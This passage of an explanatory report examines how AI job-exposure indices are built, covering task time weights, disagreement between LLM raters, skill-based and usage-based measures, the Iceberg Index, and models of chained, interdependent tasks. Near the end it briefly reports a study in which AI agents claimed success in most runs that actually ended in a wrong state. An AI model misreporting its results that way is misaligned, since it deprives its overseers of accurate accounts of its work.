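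If AI could speed up two of the seven tasks, equal weights would give an exposure score of 0.29. Weighting by the estimated shares of time, the score could range from 0.13, if the two tasks were supplying tools and transporting workers, to 0.42, if they were supervising employees and employing foremen. Paying wages and recruiting look like better candidates for a language model, and they would give 0.30, close to the equal-weight score. Time weights matter only when the exposed tasks take up an unusually large or small part of the job, as with the massage therapists whose exposed tasks filled 16% of their time.

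The shares are uncertain even if the assumption about duration holds. The standard error of the share for paying wages is 7.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 3% to 32%.

Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by counting each non-routine task as taking twice as long as a routine one. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones, but 56% when they counted non-routine tasks as taking five times as long. They consider differences of more than ten to one unlikely. That limit seems too low for office work, where a paralegal may answer an email in two minutes and spend two days on a motion.

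Time weights make little difference across the whole economy. GPT-4's 2023 ratings put about 14% of tasks in E1 and 42% in E2. When Bouquet and Sheffi applied their task shares and employment data to these labels, E1 tasks made up 15% of labour and E2 tasks 42%. Their data covered about 65% of US labour, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. Reporting shares of wages instead of labour had a larger effect. E2 tasks accounted for 51% of pay because they are concentrated in better-paid occupations.

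### The same tasks with a different AI rater

Some of the largest differences between estimates come from the choice of AI model that rates the tasks, rather than from the unit or the weights. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave several AI models the 2023 rubric and the same tasks. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement was as low as 57%.

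Yin's own article, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), reports that 14% to 51% of occupations have "high direct exposure", depending on whether GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4.5 rated them. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, the lowest figure came from Gemini and the highest from Claude. The ratio of 51 to 14 is also 3.6, so these percentages may be average exposure scores rather than shares of occupations, but the gap is large either way. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the example of accountants, whom Claude rated as highly exposed and Gemini rated much lower.

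The range can be far wider when the headline figure depends on a cut-off. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations. They calculated a score for each worker in a British survey, weighting each activity by how important the worker said it was. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model rated the activities.

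The average scores were much closer together, from 0.29 to 0.46. Every average was below the cut-off of 0.5, and a score that combines dozens of activities is unlikely to be extreme, so many jobs probably scored not far below the cut-off. A slightly more generous rater could then move many of them above it. The averaging behind the 9% estimate had the opposite effect, pulling workers below a cut-off of 0.7.

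The threshold for counting a task as exposed can have a similar effect. Henseke and colleagues normally counted a task as exposed if AI could reduce the time it takes by at least 25%. When they raised the threshold to the 50% used in the 2023 study, the share of jobs with scores above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%.

In both comparisons, the ranking of jobs changed much less than the counts. Rankings from any two of the nine models had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.92, and rankings under the two time-saving bars had a correlation of about 0.9. Such estimates are therefore more reliable for ranking jobs by exposure than for counting how many are exposed. But the ranking can also depend on the weight given to extra software. In the study by Mouchel and colleagues, the rank correlation between the calibrated index and the benchmark was 0.92 at a weight of 0.5 but only 0.54 at a weight of 0.

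Running the same model again reveals little of how much the rankings vary between models. Henseke and colleagues ran two models five times each, and the reliability of the rankings was 0.96 for one and 0.89 for the other, where 1 means perfect consistency. Reliability fell to about 0.75 both between versions of Google's models and between models from different companies. A researcher who compares only one model from each company would miss the differences between older and newer versions.

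Averaging the ratings from all nine models raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96, but reliable ratings can still be wrong. The models may have learned from the same articles about which jobs AI will affect, and averaging cannot remove a mistake they all share.

### Carrying the disagreement into studies of pay and hiring

Economists often use exposure scores to ask whether pay or employment has changed in the most exposed occupations. If they use ratings from only one model, the usual margin of error doesn't account for how the answer might change with another model. When Yin and colleagues changed the rater, one of their county-level estimates went from negative and statistically significant to positive but not significant. Yin's article nevertheless presents this as a switch from predicted job losses to predicted gains.

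Henseke and colleagues propose a way to include this disagreement in the results:

1. Calculate the exposure scores separately with each model's ratings.
2. Replace each score with its percentile rank, since the models agree more about order than about level.
3. Run the whole analysis once for each model and report the full range of results.
4. Average the results, and calculate a margin of error that includes the differences between models.

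For the last step, they use a formula that statisticians developed for missing data:

total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/*m*) × variance between raters

Here *m* is the number of raters. Suppose that each of nine estimates has a standard error of 0.01, and that the estimates themselves have a standard deviation of 0.03. The total variance is 0.0001 + 0.0010 = 0.0011, which gives a standard error of about 0.033. The true uncertainty is more than three times what any single rater's results would suggest, and about 91% of the variance comes from the choice of rater. (Henseke and colleagues treat the formula as a rough summary, because nine hand-picked models are not a random sample of all possible raters.)

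The method was applied to pay and to online job advertisements in Britain. After 2022, the pay gap between occupations at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure narrowed by about 2%. It narrowed with each of the nine raters, and their disagreement accounted for only about a twentieth of the variance. The narrowing is not evidence that AI lowered pay, because it started before ChatGPT came out.

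The results for new job advertisements were much less stable. Exposure scores from all nine raters initially showed a negative relationship between exposure and advertisements after 2022. When the researchers allowed for separate trends in jobs that people can do from home, seven raters' scores showed a significant positive relationship and two showed a small negative one. The average was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 98% of the variance came from differences between raters, so data on more advertisements would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

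## Counting skills or recorded AI use instead of tasks

AI raters disagree about tasks partly because they have little evidence. Nobody has timed workers with and without AI on most of O\*NET's tasks, so a rating is an informed guess. Some researchers instead ask which human abilities AI has or look at what people already use AI for. Both approaches need a rule for turning abilities or conversations with AI into a figure for jobs, and that rule can matter as much as the data.

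### Linking AI to human abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built the best-known index of this kind. Their 2021 version links ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to the 52 abilities that O\*NET rates for each occupation, from written comprehension to manual dexterity. They asked online crowd workers whether each application was related to each ability, and used the share who said yes as the strength of the link.

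An ability's exposure, *a*, is the sum of its links to the ten applications. An occupation's score is a weighted average:

score = (*l*₁*i*₁*a*₁ + … + *l*₅₂*i*₅₂*a*₅₂) / (*l*₁*i*₁ + … + *l*₅₂*i*₅₂)

Here *l* is the level of the ability that the occupation requires, and *i* is the ability's importance to the occupation. Suppose there are only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 5 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 1. An occupation with respective weights of 16 and 2 scores 4.6, and one with weights of 6 and 14 scores 2.2.

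Felten and colleagues rescale the scores so that the average occupation gets 0. The index can therefore rank occupations, but its scores don't correspond to shares of anyone's work. The ranking is fairly similar to the 2023 benchmark's, and *Who Uses AI* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between them. An earlier version of the index accounted for the speed of AI progress, and *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021), an OECD paper, extended that version to 23 countries.

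The formula gives reading more weight in occupations that need a higher level of it, but it uses the same link between reading and AI at every level. A lawyer who reads contracts will therefore usually be rated more exposed than a waiter who reads orders, even though contracts are harder for AI too.

The OECD's 2026 measure avoids this by directly comparing AI's capability levels with those an occupation requires. *The OECD AI exposure measure* covers nine cognitive, social and physical domains, each with a five-level scale that ends at full human equivalence. In 2025 the OECD placed current AI systems between levels 2 and 3. The measure combines the differences between AI's levels and the occupation's into an AI Capability Gap index, where a smaller gap means higher exposure.

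This makes the measure easy to update. When AI improves in one domain, the OECD can change one rating and recalculate every occupation, while a task-based study would have to rate thousands of tasks again. For the same reason, one wrong rating affects every occupation.

The rule for combining the gaps also matters. Suppose AI is at level 3 in language, 3 in problem solving and 2 in social interaction. A job that requires levels 3, 3 and 5 has gaps of 0, 0 and 3, and a job that requires 4, 4 and 3 has gaps of 1, 1 and 1. The average gap is 1 for both jobs, but the first requires social abilities far beyond AI's.

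InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) lists billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers among the occupations with a gap at or near zero, and describes this as an immediate risk of displacement. For the OECD, a gap of zero means only that AI has reached the levels of ability a job requires, which is not a forecast of job loss.

### How the Iceberg Index gets from tools to wages

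In late 2025, news reports said that AI could already replace 11.7% of the US workforce. The number comes from Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, who scored skills and reported wages. Their method has four main steps:

1. They catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools from three sources: the automation platform Zapier, a directory called OpenTools, and products that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software.
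2. They used language models to infer from each tool's description which skills it could perform. Examples from 600 occupations guided the models, another 300 occupations served as a check, and people reviewed the results.
3. They calculated a score from 0 to 100% for each of 923 occupations, based on how important and widespread each skill is and whether AI can perform it.
4. They combined the scores with employment and wages to get totals for states and the country.

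An occupation with 1,000 workers who each earn $60,000 has a wage bill of $60 million. If its score is 20%, it adds $12 million to the exposed total. Employers pay for a whole job rather than for its separate skills, so the "wage value" of a skill is only a way of dividing up a salary.

Chopra and colleagues say the index covers over 32,000 distinct skills. The O\*NET ratings they describe cover only 35 skills, 41 work activities and 33 areas of knowledge. Since 35 skills times 923 occupations is 32,305, they may have counted each skill once for every occupation.

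The 11.7% is the average score when the index covers administrative, financial and professional work. Chopra and colleagues value that share at about $1.2 trillion. (11.7% of the $9.4 trillion they give for the whole labour market would be $1.1 trillion.) The 2.2%, or $211 billion, is their Surface Index, which covers only computing and technology occupations.

"The Iceberg Index" presents the 2.2% as visible AI adoption and the 11.7% as the hidden mass of the iceberg. But both figures are calculated from the overlap between skills and AI tools, so neither measures adoption. The second is about five times larger because it covers more occupations.

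### Why 11.7% of wage value is not 11.7% of workers

Suppose 100 workers all earn the same. An index of 12% could describe any of these situations:

| Workers with some overlap | Share of each one's wage value that overlaps | Index | Workers whose skills AI covers completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| 24 | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| 12 | 100% | 12% | 12 |

The news reports assumed the last row. Even for that row, "can replace" would be too strong, because a tool that has a skill may not perform it well enough for a particular employer. *The Iceberg Index*, Project Iceberg's FAQ, correctly states that a score of 12% refers to wage value and "not 12% of jobs".

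The team's own wording made the mistake easier to make. Chopra and colleagues describe the index in some places as the wage value of the skills that AI can perform, and in others as the share of skills or the share of tasks that it can perform. They also report a separate figure, that AI can perform about 16% of classified labour tasks. In the version dated October 2025, they wrote that the Surface Index covers technology "jobs", where another version has "tasks".

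### Having the skills and doing the job

The index counts a skill if AI has demonstrated it in at least one context. Chopra and colleagues assume the skill then transfers to other occupations, and acknowledge that this makes the result an upper bound.

Suppose a job requires searching records, writing letters and scheduling appointments, and a different tool can do each. The index then counts 100% of the job's skills as covered, although no tool has more than one of them. Somebody still has to notice that a record is missing, write to the right person about it and move the appointment, but the index has no separate entry for knowing when to use each skill.

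This objection was stronger when most AI tools worked separately. A language model can now use many tools in one session, and AI agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, but access to the tools doesn't guarantee success. Suppose an agent uses each of five skills well enough 90% of the time, so its average score is 90%. On work that needs all five, it succeeds only 59% of the time if the failures are independent, but 90% of the time if they always happen together. We can't tell from a list of skills how often the failures coincide.

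Chopra and colleagues ran two checks, and neither tests whether AI can combine skills. In the first, 85% of common career moves were between occupations that their method identified as having similar skills. This is good evidence that skill profiles describe human work. However, people who change jobs can already combine their skills, so their moves provide little evidence about whether AI can.

The second check compared the Surface Index with Claude use by state. The researchers sorted states into three groups on each measure, and 69% of states fell into the same group on both. Random sorting into equal groups would give about 33% agreement. The check covers only the technology occupations behind the 2.2%, so it can't validate the 11.7%.

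The 11.7% could also be too low, because the catalogue contains only products that were already on the market in 2025 and the index leaves out robots. Chopra and colleagues call their estimate conservative because of the catalogue's limits, but they also call it an upper bound because of the transfer assumption. It can't be both, and they don't estimate which effect is larger.

### How observed exposure works

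Researchers who use records of AI use don't have to guess what a tool could do. Anthropic publishes data in which Claude has matched users' queries to O\*NET tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses one week of this data from August 2025, in which each query belongs to one of 17,659 tasks. Claude also sorted the queries into automation, where the user hands over most or all of the work, and augmentation, such as asking for an explanation or for comments on a draft. Automation made up about 40% of queries in the consumer app and 70% of those that came through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

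Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned such records into a measure they call observed exposure. Mouchel and colleagues give the formula for a task:

task score = *U* × *F* × *α*

- *U* is 1 if the data contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, and 0 otherwise. A hundred uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic.
- *F* is 1 if the task's rating in the 2023 benchmark is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
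- *α* is between 0.5 and 1. Automation gets full weight and augmentation gets half.

The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes. The table shows an invented legal job, on the assumption that *α* rises in proportion to the automated share of use.

| Task | Share of time | Uses | 2023 rating | Automated share | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
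| Draft motions | 40% | 5,000 | 1 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Research case law | 30% | 900 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Summarise records | 10% | 99 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Interview witnesses | 20% | 300 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The job's score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48. One more use of Claude to summarise records would raise it to 0.58. Another 5,000 motions would not change it if the automated share stayed the same. The score therefore reflects which tasks people use Claude for, but not how many workers use it or how often.

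The 100-use minimum excludes tasks with too little data, but it also makes small occupations look less exposed, because they have fewer people to produce those uses. Massenkoff and McCrory split uses between tasks with very similar descriptions. If they do this before applying the minimum, two tasks that evenly share 180 uses would both score zero.

The second filter makes the measure depend on expert and AI opinion. The 300 recorded uses for interviewing witnesses add nothing to the measure because GPT-4 rated the task as unexposed in 2023. Mouchel and colleagues point out that observed exposure is therefore hard to use as a test of the benchmark, since recorded use can never contradict a rating of zero.

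### Why 94% possible and 33% observed are hard to compare

The 33% reported earlier for computer and mathematical occupations is Massenkoff and McCrory's figure for observed exposure, and their theoretical figure is 94%. They conclude from the gap that AI is "far from reaching its theoretical capability". The data come from August and November 2025, and use has probably grown since then.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Every task that passes the filters scores between 0.5 and 1, so a score of 33% means the covered tasks take up between 33% and 66% of working time. If people used Claude for all possible tasks, but only as an assistant, observed exposure would be only about 47%.

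Observed exposure can also exceed theoretical exposure, depending on the rater. For data entry keyers, observed exposure is 67.1%. The 2023 benchmark puts their theoretical exposure at 89.3%, but the three newer AI raters in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) put it between 39.4% and 51.5%, which would mean that people already use AI for more of the job than it could speed up.

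A task can have recorded AI use and still be rated unexposed, because it counts as exposed only if AI can halve the time it takes. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded use in Mouchel and colleagues' data, 304 are unexposed under their calibrated index. Most of these involve some drafting or documentation, but other steps take up most of the time.

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. They found no such relationship with the 2023 benchmark alone.

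Massenkoff and McCrory describe this as "some validation", but it is fairly weak, because the projections are forecasts and the Bureau's forecasters may have had the same expectations about AI as everyone else. They also note that such forecasts have improved little on extending past trends.

### Matching conversations to broader activities

A conversation about editing a report could belong to hundreds of occupations. A method that assigns it to one O\*NET task has to choose one of them, and it tends to match too many conversations to generic tasks. Yin and Ogut cite research by Alexander Bick and colleagues in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to "Edit written materials or documents", a task found only in occupations that employ 1.6% of workers. In Anthropic's data for May 2026, document management specialists had the largest share of use of any occupation, at 5.1%,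 probably because many people with other jobs ask Claude for help with documents.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) instead used O\*NET's intermediate work activities, which then numbered 332. The researchers used GPT-4o to list every activity that matched each of about 100,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024, with separate lists for the user's goal and the AI's action. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user is repairing equipment but the AI is giving advice. In 40% of conversations, the two lists did not overlap.

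An activity counts as covered if it makes up at least 0.05% of the recorded activity. The score for an occupation is the sum over its covered activities of

completion rate × scope × weight

The completion rate is how often the AI finished what the user wanted. Scope is the share of conversations in which the AI showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and the weight is the activity's importance to the occupation. An activity with values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 adds their product, 0.08, to the score. The researchers calculate one score for user goals and one for AI actions, then average them.

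When AI use is counted by activity, each conversation counts towards every occupation that involves similar work, so small occupations no longer need 100 uses of their own. This relies on an assumption much like the one behind the Iceberg Index. If Copilot helps students gather information, the method also counts that towards detectives, because they gather information too. The categories are also vague enough that people often disagree about them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.51 between human raters and 0.40 between people and GPT-4o.

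Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% cut-off because it left the fewest occupations with either all or none of their activities covered. They found that changing the cut-off hardly affected the ranking of occupations but did affect their scores, so their results can't show what percentage of work AI applies to.

Changing the unit may also affect which workers look exposed. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between their scores and wages, while workers in the most exposed quarter by Massenkoff and McCrory's measure earned 47% more than those with no exposure. The two studies also used different products and formulas, so the unit may explain only part of the difference.

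### Whose conversations are in the data

Anthropic's customers differ from the US workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer app and 52% of use through the API. Food preparation occupations account for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of consumer conversations.

To correct for this, Yin and Ogut divided each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. The top-ranked occupations changed from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. If a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund were allocated using the original ranking, 39% of the money would go to occupations that the corrected ranking did not identify as exposed.

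The correction probably goes too far. It suits a score that rises in proportion to the number of conversations, but observed exposure stops rising once a task has 100 uses. The imbalance also partly reflects real differences in AI use. In a survey that Yin and Ogut cite, 48% of computer and mathematical workers had used generative AI at work in the past month, compared with 12% in a group of service jobs that includes food preparation. Programmers may be overrepresented among Claude's users partly because AI is more useful to them, and dividing by their share of conversations also removes that information.

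Still, the choice of data can change a study's conclusions. Yin and Ogut repeated the comparison with official employment projections using several measures of AI use. The table shows how projected growth over the decade differs for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each measure.

| Measure of AI use | Difference in projected growth |
|---|---|
| Observed exposure | −0.70 points |
| Observed exposure, corrected for Claude's users | −0.38 points |
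| Microsoft Copilot scores | −1.50 points |
| ChatGPT use by broad occupational group | +1.74 points |
| Workers' own reports of using AI at work | +1.67 points |

These measures differ in more than whose AI use they record. For instance, the ChatGPT data give every occupation in a broad group the same value. The last row casts the most doubt on the original finding because it comes from a survey of workers rather than one company's records. The survey covers only 270 occupations and is not a random sample, but it suggests that projected growth is faster in occupations where more workers use AI.

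## When the tasks in a job depend on one another

The indices described so far mostly average separate ratings of tasks, skills or activities, so each task's contribution to the score doesn't depend on the others. If summarising records is 10% of a paralegal's job, AI's ability to summarise them adds the same amount to the score whether or not it can also do the legal research.

This is reasonable for tasks that don't affect each other. But a well-drafted motion is worthless if it relies on a law that no longer exists. When every step has to succeed and failures are independent, the chance of finishing is a product:

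chance of finishing = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *p* is the success rate of each step. The table compares the two rules for workflows with ten steps.

| Success rates | Average | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| All ten at 91.1% | 91% | 39% |
| Nine at 99%, one at 20% | 91% | 18% |
| Nine at 99%, one at 60% | 95% | 55% |

The second and third workflows have the same average, but the uneven one succeeds less than half as often because its weak step is a bottleneck. Raising that step from 20% to 60% adds only 4 points to the average but triples the chance of finishing.

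Most exposure scores measure time saved rather than success, and time savings add up across steps. Multiplying success rates across steps matters when someone reads a score as the share of a job that AI could do alone.

It also makes small improvements more important than they look. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no mistakes falls to one half:

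number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With 99.5% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and with 99.9%, about 690.

### Why success rates do not simply multiply

The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that nobody corrects a mistake. Checking and retrying can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose a worker checks each of ten steps, catches every failure and lets the AI try once more. A step that succeeds 90% of the time then succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of finishing all ten rises from 35% to 90%. If the worker catches only half of the failures, the chance of finishing rises to 57%.

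These figures assume that the second attempt is independent of the first, but it often isn't. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, a group that tests AI agents. In 83% of cases, an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An agent that has failed once is therefore likely to fail again for the same reason.

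The quality of the check matters too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they review it without outside help, and sometimes make it worse. Correction works better when it uses an external check. An agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models and found that in most runs that ended in the wrong state, the agent reported success.

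Correlation between steps, unlike correlation between retries, makes finishing more likely, as with the five skills in the Iceberg Index example.

But one error can also cause others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but without written reasoning even the best model tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted more mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem, so it may matter less for current systems.

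A step can also become harder because it is part of a longer task. Zhao gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. If both halves of the long task had gone as well as the short one, the model would have got all 48 steps right in about 76% of runs, but its success rate was already below that after 24 steps. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

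Difficulties can also interact. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* compared runs that contained one hazard, such as a software fault or a malicious instruction, with runs that combined several. In the combined runs, 18.9% of the failures did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs, so testing each hazard separately would have missed them.

Researchers disagree about which of these effects is stronger over a whole task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he accepted a new analysis in which agents did better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a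 constant rate predicts.

Zhao points out that differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in the easy ones and 80% in the hard ones. It would complete about 51% of ten-step tasks. From that figure, a constant failure rate would predict 26% for twenty-step tasks, but the agent would complete 41%, because nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

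So the product is a useful starting point, but it can be too high or too low, and it is unclear which until someone has run the whole workflow.

### How automating one task can raise the value of the rest

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) multiply together the quality of each task in a job rather than its chance of success. They build on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time between essential tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

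An invented job has five tasks and takes ten hours a week. Each task gets two hours, which gives it a quality of 1, and quality rises in proportion to the time spent. The machine also works at a quality of 1. The value of the output is the product of the five qualities.

| Tasks the machine does | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Value of output |
|---|---|---|---|
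| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The gains are exaggerated, because doubling the time spent on a task doubles the quality of the work for few tasks. If quality rose only half as fast, the value with two automated tasks would be 2.37 instead of 4.63.

When two of a job's five tasks are automated, a linear index gives the job a score of 40%. If the employer wants work of the same quality as before, it needs 40% less labour, since the worker can give each of the three remaining tasks two hours and finish in six hours instead of ten. But if customers will pay for better work, all ten hours remain useful and the index overstates displacement.

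Gans and Goldfarb conclude that linear indices will overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. In the example, however, the result depends on demand. If one excellent piece of work could replace 4.63 ordinary ones, and customers wanted no more in total than before, the employer would need 78% fewer workers, so the 40% would be an underestimate. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay for a general audience, Gans also stresses demand, because lower costs may attract more customers and a better service may attract people who previously went without it.

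The same example shows why pay can rise. Before automation, an extra hour on one task raises both its quality and the value of the output by 0.5. After the other two tasks are automated, the extra hour still raises the task's quality by 0.5, but this gain is multiplied by the quality of each automated task, which is 1.67. The value of the output therefore rises by about 1.39, and the employer can afford to pay more for the hour. Whether the worker receives any of this depends on bargaining and competition. Gans adds that the effect on wages is harder to predict once employers could credibly automate the whole job.

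Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, reach a compatible result with a different model, in which the remaining tasks also become more important. They project that moderate exposure benefits workers on average, although the effect on each worker depends on their skill at those tasks.

Adoption can also happen in jumps. Suppose that each automated task in the table costs the employer 1.5 units of output. Automating one task adds only 1.44 units, so an employer who assessed each task separately would automate none of them. Automating two together adds 3.63 units and costs 3, so it is worth doing.

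This applies to a real job only to the extent that its tasks depend on one another, which none of the indices described so far measures. Two occupations with the same average exposure could have very different bottlenecks.

### Chains of steps

The order of the tasks also matters, because each time work passes from AI back to a person, someone may have to check it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, have AI do it and then check the result, or have AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, and check only the last one.

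If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. The worker's expected time on a chain is

*c* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where *c* is the time it takes to give the instructions and check the result once, and *q* is the AI's success rate at each step. A longer chain saves checks but fails more often.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take ten minutes by hand. AI can do three of them perfectly, and each unbroken run of AI steps takes six minutes to check, however many steps it contains. Sixty per cent of the steps are exposed in each arrangement below.

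| Position of the exposed steps | Work by hand | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three adjacent | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Two adjacent, one separate | 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 32 minutes |
| All three separate | 20 minutes | 18 minutes | 38 minutes |

AI saves 24 of the 50 minutes when the exposed steps are adjacent, but only 12 when they are scattered. Even if checking were instant, the job would still take 20 minutes, because the other two steps take that long.

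Long chains are less attractive when the AI is less reliable. If the AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, the totals rise slightly, to about 28 minutes for adjacent steps and 40 for scattered ones. If it succeeds at each step only half the time, the chain of three takes 48 minutes on average to get right, compared with 30 minutes by hand.

The six-minute check is the assumption most open to doubt. Demirer and colleagues argue that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI only wrote it or also did the analysis behind it. This seems unlikely for a legal motion, because a careful lawyer who hadn't done the research would want to read the cases. If each step in the chain needs its own six-minute check, the adjacent steps also take 38 minutes in total and the advantage disappears. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking could take longer for longer chains, but reply that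 adding a step still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than doing that step separately. That is true, but the extra checking makes the gain smaller.

#### Why AI may do a step that people do better

In this model, it can make sense to give AI a step that a person would do faster. One of Demirer and colleagues' examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | AI success rate |
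|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI only the third, for a total of 35.4 units of time. The second step takes a person 6 units, while AI would need 3.5 / 0.3 = 11.7. But if AI does all three steps as a chain, the total falls to 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units. A task rating would probably label the second step unexposed, even though it is worth giving to AI because it connects the first step, which is slow by hand, to the final check.

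Gradual progress in AI can therefore cause sudden changes in how people work. In another of the researchers' examples, a firm uses no AI until a measure of AI quality reaches 0.5, then uses AI for one of two steps. At about 0.92, the firm hands both steps to AI at once.

Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* considers tasks that are also linked by learning, where doing one task makes workers better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks may add little output, because workers keep doing some of the automated tasks themselves to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because workers no longer need the practice.

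### Evidence that neighbouring steps go to AI together

To test their model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know the order of the steps, which O\*NET doesn't record. They asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible order. They also used a catalogue from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners recorded the order of the steps in 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management. The exposure labels came from the human raters in the 2023 benchmark, and the records of AI use came from Anthropic.

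The first test was whether AI-run steps appear next to each other. Unbroken runs of these steps averaged 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than in random rearrangements, but long runs were still rare.

In the second test, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to be AI-run if the task immediately before or after it was. The difference shrank to 4 to 6 points when they compared tasks within the same occupational group or type of activity, which is still sizeable because only 13% of O\*NET tasks were AI-run. Whether a task two steps away was AI-run made almost no difference.

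The third test most directly addresses whether a simple share of exposed tasks is enough. It examined whether scattering the exposed steps lowers AI use when their share stays the same. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in scatter was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of AI-run steps. In O\*NET, the estimates were also negative, but small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

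Demirer and colleagues think the effect appears only in the business processes because the order of their steps is recorded rather than inferred. This is plausible, but those data have a different weakness. The researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task, and only 4% of the steps ended up with a record of AI use. Neighbouring steps with similar wording could get their labels from the same task, which would make AI use look clustered.

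The records also can't show whether people used AI for neighbouring tasks without a break between them. Two adjacent AI-run tasks could come from separate conversations, with a person checking the first before starting the second. The results fit the model, but similarity between neighbouring tasks could also explain some of them. The researchers describe the results as associations rather than causal effects.

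### Firms can redraw the job

All of these calculations take the job's list of tasks as given. Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that firms change the list when technology changes. A job that combines expert and simple tasks wastes some of the expert's expensive time. But if the firm splits the job between two people, the second has to work out what the first one did. Firms weigh these two problems against each other when they decide which tasks to group into a job.

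Demirer and colleagues include a similar trade-off in the long-run version of their model. A job's cost is the total skill it requires multiplied by the total time it takes, including time spent handing work over. In one example, dividing three tasks among three workers costs 18.5. Giving the first two tasks to the same worker lowers the cost to 18, so the firm combines them.

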